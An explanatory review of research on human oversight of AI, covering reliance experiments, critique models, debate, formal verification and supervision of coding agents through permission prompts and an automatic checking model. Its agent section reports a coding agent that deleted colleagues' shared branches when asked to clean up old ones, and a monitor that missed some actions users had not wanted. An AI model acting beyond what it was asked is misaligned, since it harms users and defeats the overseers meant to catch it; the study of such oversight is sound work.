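Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested whether explanations help people judge a model's answers. They asked 308 adults in the United States eight factual questions with two possible answers each, such as whether the lungs or the skin contain a higher percentage of water. Participants saw answers from "Theta", a fictitious language model whose replies the researchers had prepared with ChatGPT and Perplexity. Half of Theta's answers were right. Answers came with or without an explanation and with or without three clickable sources, and every participant saw each combination once for a right answer and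 once for a wrong one. Participants could open the sources but were told not to search the web.

| What participants saw | Participants correct when Theta was right | Participants correct when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% |

Explanations made participants agree with Theta more often, whether it was right or wrong. They also made participants less inclined to ask follow-up questions. When Theta was wrong, 65 per cent wanted to ask one after an answer without an explanation, but only 28 per cent did after an answer with one.

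*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations improve decisions only if they make the answer easier to check. For example, if a program reports that there is a way through a maze, people have to solve the maze themselves to check, unless the program also draws the path, which they can follow in seconds. The paper lists 29 results from earlier studies. In five of them, the explanation let people verify the answer, and each time the person and the AI together did better than either alone. In the other 24, the explanation did not let people verify the answer, and the pair did better than either alone in only three. In those three, people did just as well when they saw the AI's answer and confidence without an explanation.

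The split is a little too neat, because Fok and Weld decided for themselves which explanations allowed verification, and an explanation that visibly helped people is easy to put in that group. But the theory does explain the failures, most of which involved explanations that listed the factors behind the AI's answer. In the benefits office, a caseworker given an explanation of that kind would learn that income weighed heavily in the refusal, which would not help them check whether the income figure is right. They could check it if the explanation gave the figure and its source, such as "€2,900 a month, from line 4 of the March payslip".

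Even a good explanation may help people confirm an answer but not refute it. For example, a valid path drawn through a maze proves that the maze can be solved, but if the drawn path is faulty, there may still be another way through.

### Sources and contradictions

When Theta was wrong, sources without an explanation raised participants' accuracy by 10 percentage points. They also raised it by 6 points when Theta was right, though that gain could be due to chance. With sources, participants took about 11 seconds longer per question when Theta was right and 30 seconds longer when it was wrong. Kim and colleagues suggest that people needed the extra time to resolve conflicts between the source and the answer.

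Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source. When Theta was wrong, participants who opened a source were right 37 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for those who didn't. The difference may exaggerate the benefit of opening sources, because careful people probably open them more. Even after opening a source, participants repeated Theta's mistake in nearly two-thirds of cases. These sources were real and mostly accurate, which is not always true of the ones chatbots cite. Some participants treated the presence of links as a sign of credibility, so bad sources could do harm even if nobody opens them.

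Adding an explanation to the sources removed most of their benefit on wrong answers but helped on right ones. The better choice therefore depends on how often the model is right. If a is the model's accuracy and people behave as they did in the experiment, showing both leads to more correct decisions than showing sources alone when

79.9a + 23.1(1 − a) > 73.4a + 31.8(1 − a)

which is true if a is above about 57 per cent. With a model that is right 95 per cent of the time, people would score about 77 per cent with both and 71 per cent with sources alone. But they would also miss more of the model's errors. For every 100 answers, sources alone would lead people to catch about 0.4 more errors and reject about 6 more correct answers. That trade is worthwhile only if a missed error does more than about 14 times as much harm as a needless rejection. A wrongful refusal of housing benefit could well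 do that much harm if the only cost of a needless rejection is a second look by a colleague.

Three of Theta's 12 wrong explanations in the experiment happened to contradict themselves. One contained the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, followed by populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which make the share about half. Participants agreed with the wrong answer 70 per cent of the time when its explanation contained a contradiction and 83 per cent when it did not. With only three such explanations, something else about those questions could account for the difference. Kim and colleagues suggest that software could find and highlight contradictions. Such software would not catch the misread bonus, because a letter that treats the bonus as monthly income throughout is consistent.

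### Expressions of doubt

A model's answer can also include a warning in words. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people would rely on an answer that began with a particular phrase. They relied on it 4 per cent of the time when it began with "I'm not sure, maybe it's" and 96 per cent of the time when it began with "I am certain it's". Phrases that look interchangeable had quite different effects, with 52 per cent for "I'm pretty sure it's" and 80 per cent for "I'm pretty certain it's". A designer who wants to convey 70 per cent confidence therefore has to test phrases on users rather than choose one by intuition.

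*Examining the Impact of Large Language Models' Uncertainty Expression on User Reliance and Trust* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports an early experiment on full answers. Its 404 participants answered eight yes-or-no medical questions. Some had no AI, and the others saw answers collected from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing in July 2023, half of which were right. For one group, half of the answers began by expressing uncertainty in the first person, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". For another, half began by expressing it impersonally, such as "It's unclear, but it seems".

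People who saw answers that expressed no doubt got 64 per cent of the questions right. First-person doubt raised this to 73 per cent. With impersonal doubt the figure was 68 per cent, but the difference from 64 per cent could be due to chance. People without AI did best, at 74 per cent, which is less surprising given that the AI was wrong half the time and people without it could search the web. First-person doubt also made people less willing to use the system again.

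The researchers had assigned the doubt at random, so it did not indicate which answers were wrong. It seems to have worked mainly by making people more careful. With the impersonal wording, expressing doubt raised participants' accuracy on wrong answers from 33 to 48 per cent but lowered their accuracy on right answers from 95 to 83 per cent. These figures suggest that participants would have scored about (95 + 48) / 2, or 71 per cent, if the doubt had appeared on all the wrong answers and none of the right ones, and about (83 + 33) / 2, or 58 per cent, with the reverse placement. An office should therefore check that a model's confidence predicts its errors before it spends time on the wording.

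Later work has not found a design that reliably helps people judge answers. Kim and colleagues reviewed trials that highlighted uncertain passages or added expressions of doubt, and concluded that only some kinds of uncertainty information help. Highlighting could be useful in long texts, because a caseworker could go straight to one doubtful figure instead of distrusting the whole letter. But it also draws attention away from the rest of the text, including any errors the model makes with high confidence.

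A permanent notice that the model can make mistakes is the easiest warning to add, but it appears under right and wrong answers alike, so it can't help anyone tell them apart. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) cites a randomised trial titled *"ChatGPT can make mistakes" warnings fail*. More specific notices are more likely to help. Microsoft's design guidelines for language-model products recommend helping users understand what the system can do. A notice that the model often misreads irregular income would partly do this, and it would give the caseworker something to look for.

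### Making people think first

Sources and warnings don't help if people ignore them. Cognitive forcing is an interface step that makes users think before they accept an answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos ran the standard experiment in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). They showed people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavour. A simulated adviser, not a language model, made suggestions, and 75 per cent of the time it was right about which ingredient to remove.

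Of the 199 participants analysed, some saw the adviser's suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had one of three forcing designs, which made them choose for themselves before seeing the suggestion, click a button to see it, or wait 30 seconds for it to appear. When the adviser was wrong about which ingredient to remove, people with a forcing design followed it 48 per cent of the time, compared with 64 per cent for those who saw the suggestion immediately. They chose the right ingredient 27 per cent of the time, compared with 8 per cent. People with no adviser got 49 per cent of the same questions right, so the forcing designs recovered only part of the accuracy lost to the adviser's wrong suggestions.

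Across all questions, with right and wrong advice combined, forcing made no significant difference to accuracy. People picked the right ingredient to remove 57 per cent of the time with forcing and 56 per cent without. The adviser was wrong on 3 of the 12 scored questions in each round, so these averages imply that accuracy on the other nine fell from about 72 to 67 per cent. That drop could be chance, but it may also mean that forcing makes people more sceptical of all advice, good and bad.

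Participants found the forcing designs more complex, and when the adviser was wrong, they did best with the designs they liked and trusted least. Buçinca and colleagues also divided people by how much they enjoy mental effort. The group that enjoys it more benefited more from the forcing designs, despite trusting and liking them less than the simple ones. When the advice was wrong, the share of choices with both the right ingredient and the best replacement rose from 2 to 11 per cent in this group and from 3 to 6 per cent in the other. The researchers warn that forcing could widen the gap between the two groups. But on the easier question of which ingredient to remove, both groups improved by about 20 percentage points, so the warning may apply mainly to difficult tasks.

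The evidence is weaker for language models. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, had 214 people review plans and drafts that GPT-4o had written for five work tasks. Three of the plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step, which carried over into the draft. One group had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, another had to consider what would happen if a key step changed, a third had to do both, and a fourth had to do neither.

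The group that looked for assumptions accepted the fewest flawed drafts, and the "what if" group accepted the most. These two groups differed significantly from each other, but neither differed significantly from the group without questions. The study is therefore good evidence that the choice of question matters, but much weaker evidence that asking one is better than asking none. Participants considered the "what if" questions more helpful, so an office that chose between the two by asking its staff would probably pick the worse one. Using both kinds of question brought no clear benefit.

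Chen and Gero (2026), in *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, gave 24 people six deliberately awkward chatbots for short writing tasks:

- one accepted only prompts of at least 20 words and kept its reply to about half the prompt's length
- one made users draft their own response before it replied
- one showed its reply only while users held down the keys 1, 2, 9 and 0
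- one hid its reply again after 15 seconds
- one wrote a single sentence at a time
- one replied only with questions

All six designs increased workload and the time people took, but they also made people feel more strongly that the text was their own. The study measured effort, ownership and memory, not whether people accepted wrong answers, so it can't establish that any of the six reduces over-reliance. Its most useful finding is that extra effort helped when people put it into the task but got in the way when they put it into satisfying the interface. Chen and Gero dropped long waiting times at the design stage because the waits seemed likely to feel like a punishment.

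For the benefits office, this suggests a small forcing step aimed at a known weakness. Before the draft appears, the caseworker could type in the applicant's monthly income from the payslip, and the software would flag any difference from the model's figure. This would take a minute or two, compared with the fifteen a full check might need, and the caseworker would read the payslip without the refusal in mind. It would not catch errors elsewhere in the letter, and nobody appears to have tested it.

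Another way to limit the burden is to apply forcing selectively. Buçinca and colleagues recommend it only where it is likely to improve the decision. Yang and Ma propose adjusting warnings to the user's expertise, with fewer in fields the user knows well. When they gave models the profile of a language-technology expert, warnings appeared on 1 of 30 computing questions, compared with all 30 for the profile of a literature professor. This shows that models can follow such a profile, but the method depends on users describing their own expertise accurately.

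Some designers want to avoid interruptions. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) suggests removing effects that make a chatbot seem human, such as typing indicators and words that appear one by one. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) found that writers relied less on an AI when they were told about values it might hold. Lower reliance is not always an improvement, since a writer who takes less text from a model may leave out good sentences as well as bad ones.

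### Deciding which drafts need a person

All these designs help someone who is already looking at an answer. Jerry, Moreno and Martínez (2026), in *Human Oversight-by-Design for Accessible Generative IUIs*, start earlier, by having software decide which texts a person must review. Their example is a system that writes medication instructions for patients after a consultation, including patients with cognitive disabilities or poor eyesight. They mention public services as another possible use. The system works in layers:

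1. A language model writes the instructions within fixed templates and rules for plain language, adapted to the patient's needs.
2. Automatic checks score how readable the text is, how well it preserves the meaning of the source, and whether its facts agree with the source.
3. If a score is too low, the uncertainty is high or the text contains safety-critical passages, the system holds it back until a person has reviewed it.
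4. Reviewers approve, reject or edit the text and record their reasons.
5. Supervisors watch the number of alerts and corrections over time and adjust the rules, prompts and thresholds.

A contradiction between the text and the prescribed dose, or a missing safety warning, would trigger a review. Jerry and colleagues use the automatic scores to flag possible problems, not as final judgments, because a text can score well on readability and still confuse its reader. In this design, patients need plain language to follow the instructions, and reviewers need it to spot errors in them.

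The design would suit the benefits office, which can't check every letter thoroughly. It might catch the misread bonus if the employer's payroll data labelled the payment as annual and the software compared the letter with that label. A general score for similarity of meaning would be much less likely to catch it, because "€2,900 a month" and "€2,900 a year" are nearly the same sentence. Letters that pass the checks go out without review, so the thresholds determine how many errors reach applicants. Jerry and colleagues built the system but report no user study, so it is still unknown whether its alarms match human judgement or whether reviewers do better with it than without it.

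### Which designs do researchers test?

Belosevic (2025), in *User-Centric Design Paradigms for Trust and Control in Human-LLM-Interactions*, surveyed 60 papers published between January 2022 and August 2025 and assigned each to one of seven types of design. The most common type, with 13 papers, lets people write or build something with a model. Explanations came second with 12. Only four papers covered tools for checking accuracy, such as confidence scores and links to sources, and another four covered tools for protecting privacy. The remaining types fit models into professional work, teach people about them, or vary the style of their answers.

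Researchers have paid more attention to explanations than to tools for checking facts, although the experiments on reliance favour the tools. Belosevic's survey left out papers that did not involve users, so it can't show what share of designs nobody has tested. Even in the papers it included, Belosevic often found it unclear whether people benefit from verification features or ignore them. Many studies had few participants, and most designs rely on users knowing a good deal about AI.

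Researchers also often judge explanations by the wrong standard. In *On the Design and Evaluation of Human-centered Explainable AI Systems*, Mangold, Zietz and colleagues (2025) reviewed 65 user studies and found a lack of validated measures. For users who are new to AI, they list acceptance of the system as a design goal, along with responsible use and usability. Kim and colleagues' results show how these goals can conflict. Theta's explanations would have passed a test of acceptance, since people rated them highly and felt more confident, but they also led people to accept more wrong answers.

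### How the designs compare

The experiments used different tasks, and most measured how much people relied on models that made far more errors than current ones, so the figures are a better guide to the direction of each effect than to its size.

| Design | Effect on over-reliance | Effect on under-reliance | Time cost | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary explanations | Worse: people accepted 83% of wrong answers instead of 78% | Better: people rejected 22% of right answers instead of 33% | No significant change | Good: a large experiment that agrees with many older studies |
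| Explanations that make checking easier | Probably better | Probably better | Low if the check is quick | Moderate: five results, grouped by the theory's own proponents |
| Sources without an explanation | Better: 68% of wrong answers accepted instead of 78% | Perhaps slightly better | 11 to 30 seconds per question | Moderate: one large experiment with good sources |
| Visible contradictions | Better: 70% of wrong answers accepted instead of 83% | Unknown | No significant change | Weak: three explanations, not assigned at random |
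| Expressed doubt | Better: 8 to 15 points fewer wrong answers accepted | Worse: 3 to 12 points more right answers rejected | 11 to 23 seconds per question | Moderate: one large experiment, with doubt placed at random |
| Forcing steps with a simulated adviser | Better on the easier choice: 48% of wrong advice followed instead of 64% | Perhaps slightly worse | 30 seconds in the version with a wait | Moderate: one experiment without a language model |
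| Forcing questions about a model's plan | Depends on the question; no significant gain over asking none | No significant change | Some extra time to answer the questions | Weak to moderate: one experiment |
| Awkward chatbots | Not measured | Not measured | Higher for all six | Weak: 24 people |
| Automatic checks that send drafts to a reviewer | Unknown | Unknown | Depends on how many drafts need review | None yet from users |

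## Can AI systems help people check AI output?

Software can choose which letters a caseworker should read, but the caseworker still has to find the mistakes in them. Five minutes may not be enough time to find a mistake, or the mistake may concern a point of law that the model handles better than the caseworker does. Researchers in a field called scalable oversight want AI systems to help find mistakes too. Critique, debate and formal verification work on output that the model has already written. Reading the model's activations or training it to write more legible solutions can also help.

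### Is judging easier than producing?

Much of scalable oversight relies on answers being easier to check than to produce, and so does training on human feedback. For example, finding two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8,633 takes some effort, but anyone can quickly confirm that 89 × 97 is an answer. People usually find evaluating a model's output faster and easier than writing an ideal answer themselves, as McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) note in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*.

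The advantage shrinks when the checker has to establish that nothing is wrong. A checker can reject a letter after finding one error, but has to check all of it before approving it. Checking can also take as much knowledge as writing. A programmer who has never used a particular software library may not notice that a program uses it incorrectly.

Checking a specific alleged error is much easier than searching for any error. A person might need fifteen minutes to answer "Is anything wrong with this letter?" but needs only a few seconds to answer "Does the payslip label this payment as annual?"

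### Critique

A critique model, or critic, receives a request and an answer and lists possible flaws, each with a quotation from the answer. A person then decides which flaws are real.

McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a critic called CriticGPT from a model in the GPT-4 family. They paid programmers to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and to describe each one. The same programmers then ranked several critiques of the altered code. Since they knew where the bug was, they could easily tell whether a critique had found it. The researchers used these rankings to train the critic.

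Contractors with a median of five years' Python experience reviewed code without help, typically spending about 50 minutes on each example. CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than the contractors did. The researchers attributed the difference mainly to the contractors' shorter reviews, and to a lesser extent to gaps in their knowledge and the difficulty of the bugs. On code with naturally occurring errors, raters preferred the models' critiques to human ones 63 per cent of the time.

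The critic also raised far more false alarms than people did. Longer critiques were more likely to include the real bug, but also more likely to include trivial complaints and bugs that didn't exist. When contractors edited CriticGPT's list of comments, their reviews caught about as many bugs as the critic alone, with fewer false alarms. They often deleted the critic's comments but added their own less often, so people seem better at filtering a critic's list than at finding problems it missed.

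The researchers also ran the critic on ChatGPT training data that a human rater had called "flawless", most of which was not code. When the critic reported a problem, a second person who saw the critique substantially lowered the rating in 24 per cent of cases. Without critiques, second raters gave similarly poor ratings to 6 per cent of "flawless" answers. The two figures are not quite comparable, because the 24 per cent covers only answers in which the critic reported a problem. Some people may also have lowered a correct rating because of the critique.

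False alarms matter less if people can dismiss them quickly. Suppose that 5 of 100 draft letters contain an error, and the critic finds the error in 4 of them but also makes an unfounded objection to 20 of the other 95. If each objection takes a minute to check, the caseworker spends 24 minutes on them, compared with 25 hours for checking every letter in full. But five out of six objections are wrong, and a caseworker who gets used to that may start dismissing them unread.

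Current models are much better at finding bugs than older ones. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes a test on 21 known bugs in which programs broke a rule they were supposed to follow. Claude Mythos 5 found 11 by reviewing the code, and 20 when the researchers also supplied the rule. The newer Mythos 5.2 found 15 without the rule, whereas the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one. Memory explains some of the improvement, since recent models recalled many of the older bugs without seeing any code. But Mythos 5.2 also found five of the nine bugs that no model recognised.

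The increase from 11 to 20 suggests how people can contribute even when they are worse at finding errors. Staff at the benefits office know that one-twelfth of an annual payment counts towards each month. Putting that rule into the critic's instructions may well help more than asking for a thorough review.

### Debate

A critic's objection may sound convincing only because nobody has answered it. In debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two models argue for opposite answers and a person or a weaker model decides which is right. The hope is that lying convincingly is harder than exposing a lie. If one model argued that the applicant earned too much and the other replied that the figure included an annual bonus, the caseworker would only have to check one line of the payslip.

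Studies of debate had produced mixed results by 2024, according to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). Akbir Khan and colleagues found that debates between stronger models helped weaker judges when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not. Zachary Kenton and colleagues found that debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly when the debaters had no such advantage. In the benefits office, the model has some of this advantage because it has read the whole file and the caseworker has not, though the caseworker can open the file to settle a dispute.

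*Confirmation bias* (2025) examined people who judged the output of an AI system they knew to be right most of the time, and it describes giving them meaningful help as "non-trivial". A caseworker is in the same position as these people, whereas most debate experiments start from two answers with no presumption in favour of either.

Carro and colleagues ran experiments with 507 participants on ten scientific and technological topics that few people know well, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. About half of the participants began with a false general belief about their topic. In the debate condition, each person chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. In another condition, a single AI adviser argued for one answer, and accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent, a change that could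 easily be due to chance.

This is evidence that debate can correct mistaken beliefs, but the effect is modest. After the debate, people still chose the wrong statement about 42 per cent of the time. Guessing would give 50 per cent accuracy, and the debate group started below that, so part of the gain could come from people becoming less confident in false beliefs. The comparison also put the single adviser at a disadvantage, because the researchers assigned it the wrong answer as often as the right one.

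Combining several judges' votes, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent. Letting the judges discuss the debate did not raise it further. More confident judgments were also more often right. Of those with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100, 75 per cent were right, but these made up only about 28 per cent of the total. An office could act on the confident judgments and send the rest to an expert.

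Debate helped model judges much less reliably than human judges. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8 to 90.4 per cent, but the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent. Replacing the human judge with a small model could therefore remove the benefit.

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested four oversight games to study how oversight changes as the difference in ability between the overseer and the overseen system grows. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports that debate had the highest success rate of the four at a given difference in ability, but that success fell in all four as the overseen system became stronger. Engels and colleagues' simple version of debate also assumes that the debaters oppose each other. Two copies of one model might both miss that the bonus is annual, and then neither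 would mention it.

### Formal verification

Formal verification uses proof, rather than persuasion, to check a program. Someone writes a specification, a precise statement of what the program must do, and a person or a model writes a proof that the program meets it. A proof checker, which is ordinary software, then confirms that each step follows from the ones before. Unlike a set of tests, a proof can cover every input the specification allows.

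This arrangement suits language models because the checker rejects invalid steps. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that it therefore doesn't matter if the model hallucinates while writing a proof, since it can try again. The main obstacle to verification used to be labour. Experts took years to verify the operating-system kernel seL4, which has only about 8,700 lines of code.

In October 2026, Anthropic and the verification company Theorem announced a much larger project, in which Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries (Anthropic, *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, 2026). The proofs run to 180 million lines according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026), and a billion according to Keles's *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (2026). No overseer could read that much,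 and the checker means none has to. According to *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, a report by the Ukrainian news outlet РБК-Украина, the work also exposed bugs that years of testing had missed, including one in an image decoder that took about 64 megabytes of input to trigger.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that the proofs cover 239 test entry points and inputs under 64 megabytes, on a mathematical model of one type of processor and of Linux. Within those limits, the programs exit without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. This doesn't guarantee that the 123 libraries are correct, because a program that counted every annual bonus as monthly income could still meet that specification.

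The overseer therefore has to understand the specification instead of the code. For the benefits office, a useful specification might define monthly income as the sum of all payments, each divided by the number of months it covers. A caseworker could check that definition without knowing how to program, though someone would still have to confirm that the formal version means the same.

Specifications can go wrong in several ways, including by leaving out part of the program. kirancodes.me's *log who watches the watchers* examines lean-zip, a compression program with proofs for compression and decompression but none for the module that reads archive files. That module used a size from an untrusted file without checking it, so an attacker could crash the program. The software that runs programs written in Lean, the language of the proofs, also had a memory bug, and every such proof depends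 on that software being correct. The rest performed very well, and jmason.ie (2026), a technology blog, quotes a result of 105 million runs without a memory error in the application code.

A proof may also be valid but worthless. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes a false claim that a tool translated into Lean. The claim was that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51 (the right answer is 45). The tool declared x to be a natural number, but no natural number satisfies 3^x = 5. In logic, anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false claim became provable.

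A proof may also concern a description that doesn't match the real program. Tolmach and Klaus cite a benchmark in which models wrote formal descriptions of existing software. Nearly all the descriptions had correct syntax, but they scored only about 46 per cent on agreement with the code. Anthropic and Theorem avoided much of this problem by working on the compiled code. The problem remains in FlashProve, a project described in Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). FlashProve produces a cryptographic proof that a particular model generated a particular reply, but its developers don't promise that their paper, formal proofs and running code all agree, and someone has to read the formal statements by hand.

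Keles recommends naming the properties that have been proved instead of calling software "formally verified". He also argues that the parts of a system close to its users have no single standard of correctness. The benefits office could verify its income calculation, but nobody can write a complete specification of a fair letter or a good reason for leaving a job.

### When the helper is wrong

A critic trained on much the same text as the model it checks may make the same mistakes. Suppose that 5 per cent of draft letters are wrong and the critic misses a fifth of the errors. If its misses are unrelated to how the errors arose, 1 per cent of letters go out with an undetected error. But if half the errors come from a misunderstanding that the critic shares, and it misses all of those, 3 per cent do. An office can reduce this overlap by using a different company's model or, better, by adding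 checks that don't involve a language model. Carro and colleagues' results give some support to mixing models. Discussion raised the accuracy of panels of seven varied judges from 58.3 to 64.3 per cent but did not help panels of identical judges. In the identical panels, judges with the right answer were more likely to switch to a wrong majority's answer than the reverse.

Model judges also have biases. They can favour whoever speaks last, and in a study cited by Tolmach and Klaus they missed a quarter of faulty specifications. Some biases are easy to counter once measured. For example, Carro and colleagues presented every debate in both orders. Human judges are biased too, as the false beliefs in the same study show. But one model may judge millions of answers, so a slight preference affects all of them in the same direction. McAleese and colleagues warn that critics could add consistent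 new biases to training data even as they remove human ones.

A wrong critique can persuade both people and models. When Claude Sonnet 4 acted as a judge and its instructions gave it a true general belief, questioning a single adviser lowered its accuracy from 92 to 75 per cent. The best protection is to require evidence that doesn't depend on how well the critic argues. In Anthropic's test of known bugs, a discovery counted only if the model supplied an input that made the faulty and repaired programs behave differently. The benefits office could likewise require every objection to cite a line in the file. This rule wouldn't help with objections about tone or fairness, or with errors the critic never mentions.

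The hardest problem arises when the critic misses an error, because a caseworker who sees an empty list of objections will probably approve the letter. The caseworker is then relying on the critic instead of the writing model. This could still be an improvement if fewer wrong letters reach applicants, which the office can measure. When the office plants errors in the daily batch, it should include some that the critic is known to miss. If caseworkers catch none of those, the critic may still be worth having, but the office should count the letters as machine-checked.

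### Does this count as human understanding?

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 shows that people can know something is true without understanding why. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, produced it with Claude as 17 million lines of Lean. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* reports that two independently written checkers accepted the proof, and that the mathematician Daniel Litt said no human yet understands it. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University replied "Not yet" when asked in effect whether a successful check meant understanding, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026).

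People can nevertheless rely on the result, because mathematicians have known exactly what the hypothesis states since 1859. New software rarely comes with such a short and familiar statement of what it should do. Gavran (2026) writes in *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later* that AI agents leave "a hole in our understanding" of the programs they write, and sees this as a reason for the new interest in verification. A proof gives readers that missing understanding only if they understand the statement it proves.

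Sterz and colleagues argue that overseers need to know only enough to prevent the harm. AI help can meet that standard when it leaves people with a question they can answer themselves. If an AI critic's objection leads a caseworker to check the payslip and see the word "annual", the caseworker understands the error as well as if they had found it alone. But if the critic reports "no problems found", they learn only that a second system raised no objection.

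The applicant still needs a reason they can dispute, which neither a debate verdict nor a proof that the software never crashes provides.

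## Can people oversee models that act as agents?

Critics, debates and proofs check what a model has finished writing. An agent is a language model that uses tools to carry out a task in many steps, with little human direction. It may already have acted by the time anyone checks. Suppose the benefits office replaces its letter-writing model with an agent that opens each application, emails employers about missing payslips, works out the income, records the decision in the payment system and sends the letter. A caseworker can correct a wrong figure in a draft, but can't take back an email that has told an employer about an applicant's claim.

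The caseworker also has more to check. If the agent takes 40 steps per application and the caseworker spends 15 seconds on each, the checks take ten minutes, twice what the office allows for the whole case. Many steps leave no trace in the letter, so even a careful reader won't find out that the agent opened another applicant's file. The caseworker was already both user and overseer, but they could read a draft letter when they were ready. An agent works while they are doing something else and interrupts them when it needs permission.

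Most evidence on how people oversee agents comes from software developers, who adopted them early. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code read and edit a project's files and run commands on the developer's computer.

### From the plan to the click

Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call* reports that when Anthropic introduced an automatic alternative in March 2026, Claude Code still asked for approval by default before each file write and shell command (a typed instruction to the computer). An example in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, adapted from the company's log of incidents, helps show what can go wrong with such an approval request. A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". Branches are parallel versions of a project in which people work on separate changes. Some are only on one developer's computer,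 and others are on a server that colleagues share. The agent listed the shared branches, selected some by matching their names to a pattern, and issued a command to delete them.

Suppose the agent had to ask before running each command. The developer tells it to delete old branches, meaning the ones on their own computer, and turns to another task. The agent wrongly takes "old branches" to include the shared ones, but no prompt appears because it hasn't tried to do anything yet. It then asks to list the branches, and the developer rightly approves, since a list does no harm. Next it asks to run the deletion, and perhaps one word in the command shows that the branches are on the shared server. The developer approves the command because they were expecting a deletion.

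The developer could have prevented the harm, because the button worked. But the prompt didn't show whose work the branches contained, and finding out would have taken several minutes. Refusing would also have held up the task until the developer explained what was wrong. If this was the sixtieth prompt of the day, the previous 59 had probably been harmless. Anthropic calls it "approval fatigue" when people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

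### How carefully do people approve?

Claude Code users accepted 93 per cent of permission prompts according to Anthropic's first account, and 97 per cent according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). These figures alone don't prove that users were careless, because a perfect overseer would also approve 97 per cent of requests if only 3 per cent deserved refusal. Users also rejected 39 per cent of the plans Claude presented, so they were willing to refuse.

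A better test is to plant a dangerous command and see who refuses it. Anthropic had a research vendor do this with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not what the test measured. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 per cent) refused it. Testers refused about 17 per cent of the commands that appeared early in a session and about 5 per cent of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

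Anthropic tested "auto mode", in which a second model approves or blocks actions on the user's behalf, on the same commands. Auto mode blocked 937 of them, or 89 per cent. The testers stopped only six of those it let through, so requiring their approval as well would have raised the total blocked to 943.

The testers weren't working on their own projects, where a mistake would have affected them, so people at work may do better. Those who got through more than 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest, which would exaggerate the effect of fatigue. And Anthropic published the results to justify a change to its own product. Still, a detection rate of 14 per cent for clearly dangerous commands is so low that step-by-step approval seems unreliable despite these reservations.

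In auto mode, the checking model receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so that those explanations can't influence its decision. It missed 17 per cent of the 52 real actions in an earlier evaluation that went beyond what users had wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as having the user's consent. A request to "clean up", for example, can be mistaken for permission to delete. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

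Many users had already stopped reviewing each action. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks, and 62 per cent of users had either used that mode or told the software not to ask again about shell commands. Without an automatic check, then, there would often be no check at all. Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. It found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. However, users chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

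Experience changes how people supervise agents. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* analysed millions of interactions with the company's models. According to a summary, *measuring agent autonomy anthropic*, new users let Claude Code approve everything automatically in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with at least 750 sessions did so in more than 40 per cent. But the rate at which people interrupted the agent also rose with experience, from 5 to about 9 per cent. Experienced users seem to stop approving each action and instead intervene when something looks wrong. This may be a better use of their attention, though the figures don't show how many harmful actions users stopped in time.

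### What developers check instead

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) is based on interviews in the summer of 2025 with 17 experienced developers about how they supervise agents. The developers did much of this work before the agent started, by listing things it must never delete, splitting large tasks into small ones and arguing with it about the plan. They reviewed the code afterwards but rarely watched the agent at work.

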